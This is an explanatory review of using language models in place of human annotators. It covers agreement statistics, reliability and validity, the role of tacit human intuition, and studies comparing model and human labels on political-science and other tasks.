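# Language-model data in place of human annotation: missing human intuition and dataset validity

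## Background: what human annotation supplies and what a model puts in its place

In human annotation, people use their judgement to attach a label, score or comment to an item. For example, someone might mark a post as hateful or decide whether an article is about economic policy. Machine-learning researchers train and test their systems on collections of these labels. Social scientists use them as measurements, for example to count how often a country's press wrote about economic uncertainty in a given month. The labels used to come from research assistants or from online workers paid by the piece. Since late 2022, researchers have given more and more of this work to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can label texts by following written instructions, and they can also generate the texts to be labelled.

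Whether model-generated data can replace human data depends on what the annotators supplied, which was more than labels.

### From a pile of texts to a gold label

Suppose a political scientist wants to know what Twitter users said about content moderation, the practice of screening posts and removing or flagging those that break a platform's rules. Choosing which tweets to annotate already requires judgement. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), advise picking texts that represent the material the dataset is for, and checking them for errors and bias before annotation begins.

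Next she writes a codebook, the definitions and rules that every annotator has to apply. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) printed the one they used for this topic in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. A tweet is relevant if it discusses platforms' moderation practices or governments' regulation of them. A tweet that is itself a piece of moderated content is irrelevant, and their example is a Donald Trump tweet that Twitter had labelled as disputed. The rule exists so that different annotators classify that tweet the same way, since many careful readers would otherwise have called it relevant.

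Codebooks usually need revision once people try to use them. Klie and colleagues recommend piloting the codebook on a small set with many difficult cases, revising it, and then annotating in batches with a check after each one. They also repeat an old warning from content analysis that if the people running the project do the pilot themselves, they may rely on knowledge that isn't in the codebook and that later annotators won't have.

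In the main round, two or more annotators label the same items independently, sometimes with a few items mixed in whose answers are already known. When the annotators disagree, the final answer comes from an expert, a majority vote, or a statistical model that weights each annotator by estimated reliability. Klie and colleagues found that most projects reporting this step used majority voting, and that only three datasets used a statistical model. The final answer is called the gold label, and users of the dataset treat it as correct.

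Gold labels can contain many errors. The same review cites estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for recognising names in text, and up to 30% in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels. The review covers 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. It rates the quality management as good or excellent in a majority of cases and subpar in 30%. Human annotation is therefore uneven in quality, and a study that scores a model against gold labels will count some of the annotators' mistakes as the model's.

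### What the model takes over

The mildest change is to keep the texts that people wrote, such as tweets, and have a model produce the labels, known as synthetic labels. Anyone who doubts a label can have a person read the same text and compare their judgment with the model's.

A model can also write the texts that people label, for instance when researchers need many examples of a rare kind of complaint. People still make the judgements, but they are judging a model's imitations of complaints, and no codebook can make up for the kinds of complaint that the model never writes. A model can also do both jobs, as when a researcher asks for two hundred angry hotel reviews and receives texts already labelled "angry". A synthetic corpus consists of texts or dialogues that a model wrote, wholly or partly.

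Researchers often discuss labeling existing data and generating new data under one heading, as the survey *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) does. *Beyond Human Annotation* (Ying, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data for software that reads visually complex documents, sorts the methods by what already exists. A researcher who has documents but no labels needs automated annotation, and one who has neither needs generation from scratch. The distinction matters most for checking the data. Ying and colleagues write that automated annotation shifts the human's task from creation to verification, and it is fairly clear what verifying a label involves. Verifying a written text is harder. Klie and colleagues note that agreement and adjudication usually do not apply to text production. Two people can write different test questions without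 disagreeing about anything.

### Measuring agreement

For labels, the usual check is inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage misleads when one label is rare. Take two coders who each read 100 texts, each mark 10 as positive, and agree on 90. There is only one way to fill in the table:

| | Coder B: positive | Coder B: negative | Total |
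|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: negative | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ninety per cent sounds excellent. But suppose both coders had labelled at random, each keeping to a rate of one positive in ten. They would both have said "positive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the texts and both "negative" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the coders actually filled:

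κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These coders disagree on 10% of texts, compared with the 18% expected by chance, so they disagree more than half as often as they would by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a measure of agreement on the positives alone. Here the coders agree on 5 positives out of an average of 10 each, or 50%. If the positives are the hateful posts that the study set out to find, this 50% is the main concern.

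In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), one pair of coders agreed on only 75% of 40 articles but reached a kappa of 0.47, slightly higher than that of the pair in the example, who agreed on 90%. About 61% of the articles in the Polish sample were positive, so chance would have produced much less agreement than in the example. Pooled over three pairs, 87.5% agreement gave a kappa of 0.74. Because 40 articles is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the first pair runs from 0.16 to 0.73, which is compatible with coders who barely agree beyond chance and with coders who agree rather well.

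Kappa can also be very low when annotators rarely disagree. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked samples of a model's output and judged the great majority correct, but kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one of them gave every item the same label. The paper attributes this to the skewed labels and points to Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient that stayed high. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect can arise because one outcome is in fact that common or because a rater favours it. Kappa alone does not show which. But a kappa of zero is still reasonable when an annotator never uses the second label, because that annotator has given no evidence of being able to recognise it.

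Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing labels, more than two annotators and ordered scales, so *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses it for mixed groups of people and models. Alpha is 0.45 for the hundred texts above.

### Reliability and validity

High agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that a second round of labelling would give much the same labels, but it does not show that the labels mean what the researcher takes them to mean. If a codebook counts any post containing a slur as hateful, two coders could apply it with almost no disagreement and still mark as hateful the posts of people who quote the slur to complain about it. Klie and colleagues state that validity requires reliability but is not guaranteed by it, and that nobody can measure validity directly.

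Dataset validity is how well a dataset supports the use or conclusion its makers intend.

- Does the label measure the intended concept? With the slur codebook it doesn't.
- Do the items cover the range of things that occur in the world? A faultlessly labelled set of hotel reviews, all written by a model in the same tidy English, may contain none of the reviews that are half a sentence long, or sarcastic, or about somebody else's hotel.
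- Do conclusions drawn from the data hold? They can fail even when mistakes are few, if the mistakes pile up on one side of a comparison, and label errors can go as far as reversing a finding.

A dataset is therefore valid only for particular uses. The synthetic hotel reviews might be good for testing whether a website displays long reviews properly, but useless for estimating how often guests complain.

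*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes a slightly different usage in medical statistics, where "validity" means agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" means agreement between raters. This convention is harmless only if the gold standard is correct and measures the right concept. A model that reproduced expert labels made under the slur codebook would count as valid in the medical sense, even though it would repeat all the codebook's mistakes.

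### ChatGPT against the crowd

Researchers turned to models because people are slow and expensive. Trained coders tend to produce good data, but at considerable cost. The cheap alternative was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace launched in 2005 where anyone could post small tasks for strangers to do for a few cents each. Researchers often worried about the quality of this work, particularly for complex tasks and languages other than English. By the end of 2022 they had begun trying GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, in place of crowd workers, for instance in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022). *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) recounts an early experiment in which data labelled by GPT-3 worked as well as human-labelled data on several language tasks, at a fraction of the cost.

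In March 2023, Gilardi and colleagues published a comparison of ChatGPT and MTurk workers that later papers took up. They had a codebook and 6,183 tweets and news articles labelled by political science students they had trained. They gave the same instructions to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), without worked examples, and to MTurk workers in the United States who had Amazon's "Masters" status and an approval rate above 90%. The tasks ranged from judging whether a text was relevant to choosing among fourteen ways of framing a policy. Measured against the students' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the MTurk workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. At those rates, labelling their largest sample of 2,382 tweets once costs about $7 with ChatGPT and over $200 with MTurk.

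The result was striking for its time, but narrower than the title suggests. Gilardi and colleagues scored accuracy only on texts where both trained coders had given the same label, which removes many of the hard cases. ChatGPT also tended to do better on tasks where the trained coders agreed more. It still made many errors on some tasks where it outperformed the crowd workers. On the yes-or-no relevance tasks, its accuracy ranged from 83% for tweets by members of Congress to 59% for a new sample of tweets from 2023, where it had trouble with posts about the suspension of particular users.

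The agreement figures need even more care. Two MTurk workers gave the same label 56% of the time and two trained coders 79%, while ChatGPT reached 91% at its default setting and 97% with its randomness turned down. None of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement, and the ChatGPT figures compare two runs of the same model. Agreement between people is informative because they read the text separately. Two runs of one model that agree 97% of the time may be repeating the same mistakes, and ChatGPT's evidently sometimes did, since its accuracy was as low as 59% on one task.

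Follow-up work soon widened the claim. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human annotators on political tweets and another in which freely downloadable models also beat MTurk workers. Researchers were just as quick to publish warnings. The 2024 history of GPT annotation cites one researcher who found ChatGPT inconsistent with itself, and others who concluded that performance varied so much by dataset and task that each new task needed validation against human experts.

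### The market for human judgement in 2026

The model in that 2023 comparison is long obsolete, and recent ones match careful human coders on some tasks. Mechanical Turk, which supplied the crowd workers in the comparison, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, as Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm. Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment", so it is unclear whether language models caused the closure. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a worker organiser who described years of neglect and competition from newer platforms. The same article mentions a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Some of the "human" labels from the platform's last years were therefore probably synthetic, and cost more than labels obtained directly from a model.

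The platform has shrunk, but according to The Next Web the market for human data has grown, and its newer firms sell expert annotation and hand-picked workforces. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports. That averages over $130 per person per day, in a trade that used to pay cents per task. In November 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Foody argues that professional work depends on knowing how a task gets done and how a particular company wants it done, and that no model inherently has either kind of knowledge. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells that knowledge, but AI companies are evidently paying for it.

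Paid annotation now looks different from the old piecework. A Chinese-language feature by 科技迷M (2026), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took hours. According to the feature, this work is in demand because a computer can check whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. In annotation terms, these people are writing the codebook, which models can then apply at a scale no crowd could match. This works to the extent that professionals can put into words how they recognize good work.

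## What "human intuition" means in annotation and how its absence would show

Critics of synthetic data often complain that language models lack human intuition. This complaint is too vague to test because it doesn't specify where in a dataset the lack would show. Intuition here means judgement that people make from experience, without a stated rule. It is not directly observable, but it should leave traces in people's labels and behaviour that are missing from a dataset made without it.

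### Knowing more than one can tell

Professionals find it hard to write down how they recognise good work. Polanyi (1962) offered an explanation in *Tacit Knowing*: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how. Medical students can learn every symptom from a textbook and still need bedside practice before they can diagnose anyone. People recognise a friend's face at a glance, even though almost any description of it would fit millions of strangers.

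Polanyi argues that a person recognises a face by relying on its features without attending to them, and stops seeing the face as a whole if she attends to them one by one. Listing criteria for a codebook is therefore different from judging, and an expert's list will probably be incomplete. Worked examples help only partly. Polanyi also argues that definitions of things in the world end in pointing at instances, and that the learner has to work out for himself how to get from those instances to new ones. An annotator who has read a definition of "hateful" and five sample posts has to do this at the first post that resembles none of the samples.

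Researchers can sometimes narrow the gap between what experts recognize and what they can explain. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through particular incidents and drew out the cues they used. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other nurses now learn them in a training course.

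Many hunches aren't as good as the nurses'. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of firefighters, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer valid cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them. A fire commander judging whether a building will collapse meets both conditions, but a trader picking stocks doesn't, because any public cue to a stock's future is already reflected in its price. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that a hunch is sound. One physician in the early twentieth century felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunch that they were about to develop typhoid, and his hunches seemed right because his unwashed hands infected them.

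A model can be missing useful human intuition only on tasks where annotators have cues to go on and have practised with feedback. An annotator deciding whether a post is sarcastic has practised since childhood, among people who let her know when she got it wrong. She has neither cues nor practice for guessing from one post how its author will vote in ten years, so a model without her intuition is missing nothing useful for that task.

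### Judgement as weighted cues

Psychologists can study a judge's unstated criteria without asking about them. Egon Brunswik's lens model treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. Suppose people read hotel reviews and guess how likely each guest is to return. The cues might be the star rating, the length of the review and whether it mentions the staff. A regression on the guesses estimates the weight that a judge gives each cue, and a second regression, on who actually came back, estimates the weights that would have worked. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that links the two:

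r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here r is the correlation between the guesses and the outcomes. G measures how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts the outcome. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and Rₛ measures how consistently the judge applies the weights. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge makes good use of something the researcher left out, or combines the cues in a way that a simple sum misses.

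Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 task settings. On average r was 0.55. Replacing each judge with an equation that used the judge's own weights would have raised the average to 0.64, because the equation applies those weights consistently. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that such equations are more accurate than the judges they model, and found no clear evidence that this depended on whether the judges were experts. So a good part of the difference between human judgement and a mechanical rule is inconsistency, which makes a dataset worse.

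C is the closest this research comes to measuring intuition. It averaged only 0.05, but it was 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, as annotators do when they read a text. Karelaia and Hogarth interpret the difference as a sign that judges relied on information the investigators had not included.

The same method works on language models. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used regression to estimate how the European Court of Human Rights weighted 45 features of 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial, and then estimated how ten models weighted them. They scored similarity from −1 (opposite weights) to 1 (the same weights), and the models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When they described the court's weights to the lowest-scoring model, its score rose to about 0.70, so that model could largely follow a policy recovered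 from past decisions.

A second test, on consumer credit decisions, went differently. Five models were all between 44% and 54% accurate on a sample where half the applicants were good risks, but one approved 5.5% of applicants and another approved 68%. Accuracy alone would have hidden this difference. Describing the bank's weights to the models barely helped, and imitating the bank more closely might not have been desirable anyway, because its historical decisions gave weight to sex and foreign-worker status.

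### Asking for a view or for a rule

Whether a dataset needs annotators' intuition depends on what its makers asked them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply someone else's rule. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, because annotators' own sense of what is hateful would interfere with applying the policy.

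Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
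| Apply the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other as little as annotators asked for their own opinion, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Many datasets that look rule-based may therefore consist largely of personal views. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground because such a dataset neither surveys opinion properly nor encodes one policy.

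Low agreement is a fault in rule-based annotation, because it means someone misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear. When annotators give their own views, low agreement may instead reflect real differences of opinion, which are what the annotation is meant to record. A model that always gives the same answer therefore looks excellent by the standard of rule-based work but could be useless as a survey of opinion.

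Even detailed guidelines have gaps, which annotators have to fill with personal judgement. The finished dataset seldom shows where they did so. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on for an item, and cites one exception, a project on antisemitism. Without that record, nobody can tell which labels follow from the guidelines and which come from an annotator's own judgement.

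### Where each kind of intuition would show

Experienced annotators who share knowledge that isn't in the codebook should agree on the cases it doesn't settle more often than its written rules can explain. A dataset made without this knowledge would match theirs on the clear cases but contain errors on the unsettled ones, often from reading the rules too literally, and a high overall score could hide those errors. For example, most people see that applying a "no dogs" sign to a blind visitor's guide dog would follow the rule's wording but not its purpose.

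Models apparently detect this kind of thing too. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), models' judgements about rule violations followed both the purpose of a rule and its text, as human judgements do. This held under varied prompts, though on one set of stories the models leaned unexpectedly towards the text. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that large-scale training on text does not prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning. It compares models' probabilities with the share of people who say that a piece of wording covers a given case, using answers from 1,346 people, about 30 per case. That share is harder to match than the majority answer.

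Felt reactions are hard to isolate in annotations. If annotators rate how upsetting a story is, their ratings should reflect details that the instructions don't mention, such as a child's shoes in an otherwise dry accident report. Ratings made without any such reaction might follow the emotional vocabulary instead and give the dry report a low score. But a model doesn't need feelings to reproduce their effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models choose a premium product more often when the prompt contains a cue about pleasure rather than practicality. Every model did, as people do, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it with the pleasure cue. The sizes of the effects were odd, though. Describing the purchase as a special treat raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card raised them by only 36%, although similar changes affect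 people substantially. A dataset like this would get the direction of the effects right but their relative sizes wrong, so it would be a poor guide to how strong each effect is.

Annotators' experience of belonging to a group should lead different groups to label some items differently. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. In a dataset made without this experience, the differences would shrink or reflect stereotypes of what each group finds objectionable. A model can estimate a group's opinion without having lived as a member, but checking the estimate requires labels from the group.

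Inventiveness matters when people write the items, and it shows only across the whole collection. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle that asks for one word to go with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone who hears it agrees that it fits. A reviewer who approves a thousand synthetic test questions one at a time is like the person who hears the answer. She can confirm that each question is valid, but not see which questions an inventive writer would have added. A lack of inventiveness shows up as repetition, and *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports many near-duplicates among generated texts. It also reports that, for two tasks about grammar, matching the human dataset's number of usable items often required generating 3 to 25 times as much text. Some of the extra text was needed because of settings that deliberately reduce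 a model's randomness, so the amount doesn't measure inventiveness alone.

In conversation, people respond to what the other speaker has just said, sometimes by misunderstanding, objecting or changing the subject. In a dialogue without such responses, each turn would be plausible but would fit almost as well after a different turn. Researchers have found this weakness in synthetic counselling sessions.

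### What users notice and model judges miss

Chatbot users respond spontaneously when an answer disappoints them, often by explaining what was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests whether these remarks contain anything a model could not have worked out alone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues began with 500 difficult user requests and a strong model's answers. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, made four damaged versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping a name, or inverting a logical condition. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts becomes a command that deletes all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback explaining how to fix each of the 2,000 damaged answers. For a second dataset, they took 1,000 cases of real feedback from recorded conversations.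 Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every answer twice, once with the feedback and once without.

| Answers and revising model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback | Judge prefers the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Damaged answers, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
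| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only the pairs in which the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other one didn't. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, should have preferred the fixed answer every time. (It could also declare a tie, so random guessing would not score 50%.) A judge model could detect the errors when almost nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to its damaged version at least 96.6% of the time. It made mistakes when two revisions differed in many ways at once. Feedback had led to more changes of substance and fewer of style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues find that the judge favours style.

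Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models tend to judge revisions less accurately when they cannot solve the problem unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the right one 87.7% of the time for problems it could solve unaided and 72.2% of the time for problems it could solve only with feedback. They speculate that users supply a signal that is absent from the model's weights.

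The evidence for that is weaker than the title suggests. In the experiment with damaged answers, a model wrote the feedback knowing what the damage was, so those results show the value of being told the answer. Only the real conversations contain human feedback, and there another model decided whether each problem had been fixed. Its decisions matched a human check well on the damaged answers (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (kappa 0.24), so the 34% figure depends on the least reliable measurement in the study. Some of what users add is simply knowledge of what they wanted. That is still a problem for a synthetic corpus, because a simulated user that runs on the same model will probably complain about the faults the model can already find.

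### Believable data and legitimate data

Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, object to model-generated data on more general grounds. Statisticians have long used synthetic data. For example, an agency that cannot publish people's census records can fit a statistical model to them, release artificial records and compare these with the originals. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and there is no original dataset to compare their output with. Researchers who use that output as evidence about people assume that the training text contains the opinions of social groups and that a suitable prompt will elicit the opinions of the right group. Rossi and colleagues consider both assumptions unproven.

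They are unimpressed by the usual checks. One is whether the output looks human, which is enough for a character in a computer game but does not justify conclusions about real people. Another is whether a model reproduces a famous experiment, such as Stanley Milgram's on obedience. The model's training data probably includes accounts of Milgram's work, and later researchers have repeatedly questioned how well such experiments represent human behaviour. A match may show only that the model has learned the accepted account. Output that pointed to something new about people would also fail this check.

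As an example of what can go wrong, Rossi and colleagues cite a social media simulation whose makers attributed hostile replies to posts that "trigger or upset" the simulated users. A language model cannot be upset, so the explanation fails even if the replies look realistic. Rossi and colleagues also hold that knowledge about people depends on who produced it and from what position. Real participants can refuse a question or tell the researcher that it makes no sense, but they lose that power when a model answers in their place.

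The essay mostly reviews work with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its remarks about what models can't do are dated. Its argument about the missing original still holds, because a better model doesn't supply one, but the argument applies to some uses far more than others. A company that has a model apply its content policy can check the labels against the policy, and it isn't inferring what anyone thinks. Own-view labels, however, count as evidence only if they reflect what actual people think.

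### If the difference leaves no trace

A sceptic can object that a lack of intuition cannot harm a dataset if it leaves no measurable trace. The logic is sound, because if people and a model gave identical labels to identical items, every analysis would produce the same results.

In practice researchers know only that two datasets agree on the statistics they computed. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* tests whether agreement within a group of annotators changes when a model replaces one of them. The model passed on film ratings but not on ratings of political claims. If the members of a group hardly agree to begin with, even random ratings would leave their agreement about the same. Passing this test on a matter of taste may therefore be little evidence that the model shares anyone's taste, or that judging taste doesn't require a human.

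Sometimes the data show signs of missing human intuition, but the chosen evaluation method doesn't detect them. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) compared 50 real doctor–patient dialogues with 50 synthetic ones. A model, DeepSeek-v2, rated the two sets almost the same, scoring the real dialogues between 8.78 and 9.18 on the various criteria and the synthetic ones between 8.40 and 9.06. Human experts rated them further apart, giving the real dialogues 9.67 to 10 and the synthetic ones 7.51 to 8.49.

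In Laubrock's (2026) *Represented but misread*, German students wrote short chat messages and two commercial models wrote imitations. Given one message of each kind, human readers would rank the pair correctly about 82% of the time. Four commercial models, including the two that had written the imitations, labelled at most 16% of the imitations as AI-written. Part of this was a strong bias toward answering "human", since the largest model's confidence ratings did sort the messages better than chance. Simple word counts also separated the human and AI texts well. The internal states of six openly available models contained enough information for classifiers Laubrock trained on them to do the same, but those models' answers didn't use it.

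A critic of synthetic data can therefore answer the sceptic that missing human intuition may have effects nobody has measured. Critics can abuse this reply, because there is always something else to measure. It is convincing only when the critic names the measurement and explains why it matters for the intended use. For example, someone who thinks a synthetic set of customer complaints lacks inventiveness can count the distinct kinds of complaint in it and in a human-written set of the same size. If the counts match, and the human set contains no kind that the synthetic set lacks, that criticism fails.

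Sceptics who say that missing human intuition leaves no measurable trace in the data also have to support their claim. People generate data mostly because they don't have human data for the same purpose, so they can compare the two only on a sample, if at all. For everything outside that sample, the sceptics' claim is a prediction.

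## Do models and people give the same label?

The simplest way to compare people with models is to give both the same texts and the same codebook. Most studies then score the model against a human answer key, as Gilardi and colleagues did with ChatGPT, so any disagreement with the key counts as the model's mistake. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did not use a key. They report that recent models agree with people as often as people agree with each other, and that models and people have trouble with the same texts. They conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone.

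Models have done much worse in other studies. Results seem to depend on how much of what an annotator needs is in the codebook, and on whether the model follows the codebook.

### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 published papers, 13 of them from leading political science journals. They added the fourteenth, about whether United Nations speeches treat climate change as a security matter, because the concept is probably rare in the text that models learn from. For each task they drew 100 texts at random. The texts include World Bank loan conditions, medieval advice to rulers and speeches from village assemblies in South India.

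Most of the papers had no published coding instructions, so Nakamura and colleagues wrote codebooks from the descriptions in the articles, with help from GPT-5.5. The three researchers, all PhD students at Harvard, then labelled all 1,400 texts. They did not discuss difficult cases or look anything up, because the models couldn't. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), applied the same codebooks.

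Agreement among the three coders depended heavily on the task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where they agreed no more than expected by chance. Rare labels explain some of the low values. For example, the coders agreed 90% of the time when spotting commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. The table separates the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 from the other seven.

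| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement of each model with people (alpha), leaving out Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match the third person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match the third person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
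| Disagreement among models when people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when people are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Mistral 7B was the only model that fell clearly short. Among the others, medium-sized models did about as well as large ones, and freely downloadable models about as well as commercial ones.

On the seven harder tasks, the models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This can happen because everyone's labels contain slips and personal quirks, and those of both people lower the agreement between them. A model that applies the codebook more consistently adds fewer of its own. The equations that outperformed the judges they were copied from had the same advantage. Consistent with this, alpha between models and people rose by about 0.08 when Nakamura and colleagues replaced the individual coders with their majority vote.

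The middle rows of the table show whether the texts that are hard for people are also hard for models. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one coder, and split the texts by whether the other two coders agreed. On the more reliable tasks, agreement between model and coder was 89% when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. These percentages are not corrected for chance. Where "yes" is rare, most texts that the other two agreed on are obvious cases of "no", which probably accounts for part of the difference.

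The last two rows measure disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". This is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It is 0.14 when one model differs from the rest and 0.26 when two do. So the models were close to unanimous on most texts that people found clear, and typically one or two gave a different answer on the texts that people disagreed about.

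Subject experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with relevant PhDs for two of the tasks, and gave them the ten texts per task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, the same rates as the three students. The 60% rate is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

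Crowd workers agreed with the three students less than the models did. The study recruited 165 workers online, blocked copying and pasting so that they couldn't easily consult a chatbot, and gave each worker 20 texts from one task. Their average alpha with the students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. Both figures are low because half of the texts were chosen for being contested. The models agreed with the students more than the crowd did on 11 of the 14 tasks. The largest exception was a task about whether Chinese state media was describing Western dysfunction, where alpha was 0.43 for the crowd and 0.22 for the models.

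### Rewriting the codebook

If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one task, labeling whether advice given during an international crisis discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote a new codebook with sharper definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed passages. Alpha among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Röttger and colleagues saw a similar rise when they gave annotators detailed guidelines on hate speech. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

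The students had written the new rules and had already labelled these texts once, so some of their improvement may come from familiarity, but that can't explain why the crowd workers also improved. Workers who received the new codebook disagreed with each other less than those who received the old one (0.29 versus 0.42 on the measure in the table). They also agreed with the students more often (66% of the time versus 60%), but with only 20 texts this difference could easily be chance.

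### How far the result reaches

The three coders were also the authors, and they knew what they hoped to find. Reassuringly, when they compared themselves with the original human coders on three of the tasks, they found no sign that they disagreed with those coders more than with each other. The ban on discussion is a larger problem. It made the comparison with models fair, but real coding teams train together, try out the codebook and talk through difficult cases. Matching three people who have just read the instructions is an easier test for a model than matching a trained team. Nakamura and colleagues accept that their benchmark probably understates what such a team would achieve.

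Yes-or-no labels also allow fewer differences than a choice among a dozen categories. GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks that it and the other models later applied, so the wording may have suited models.

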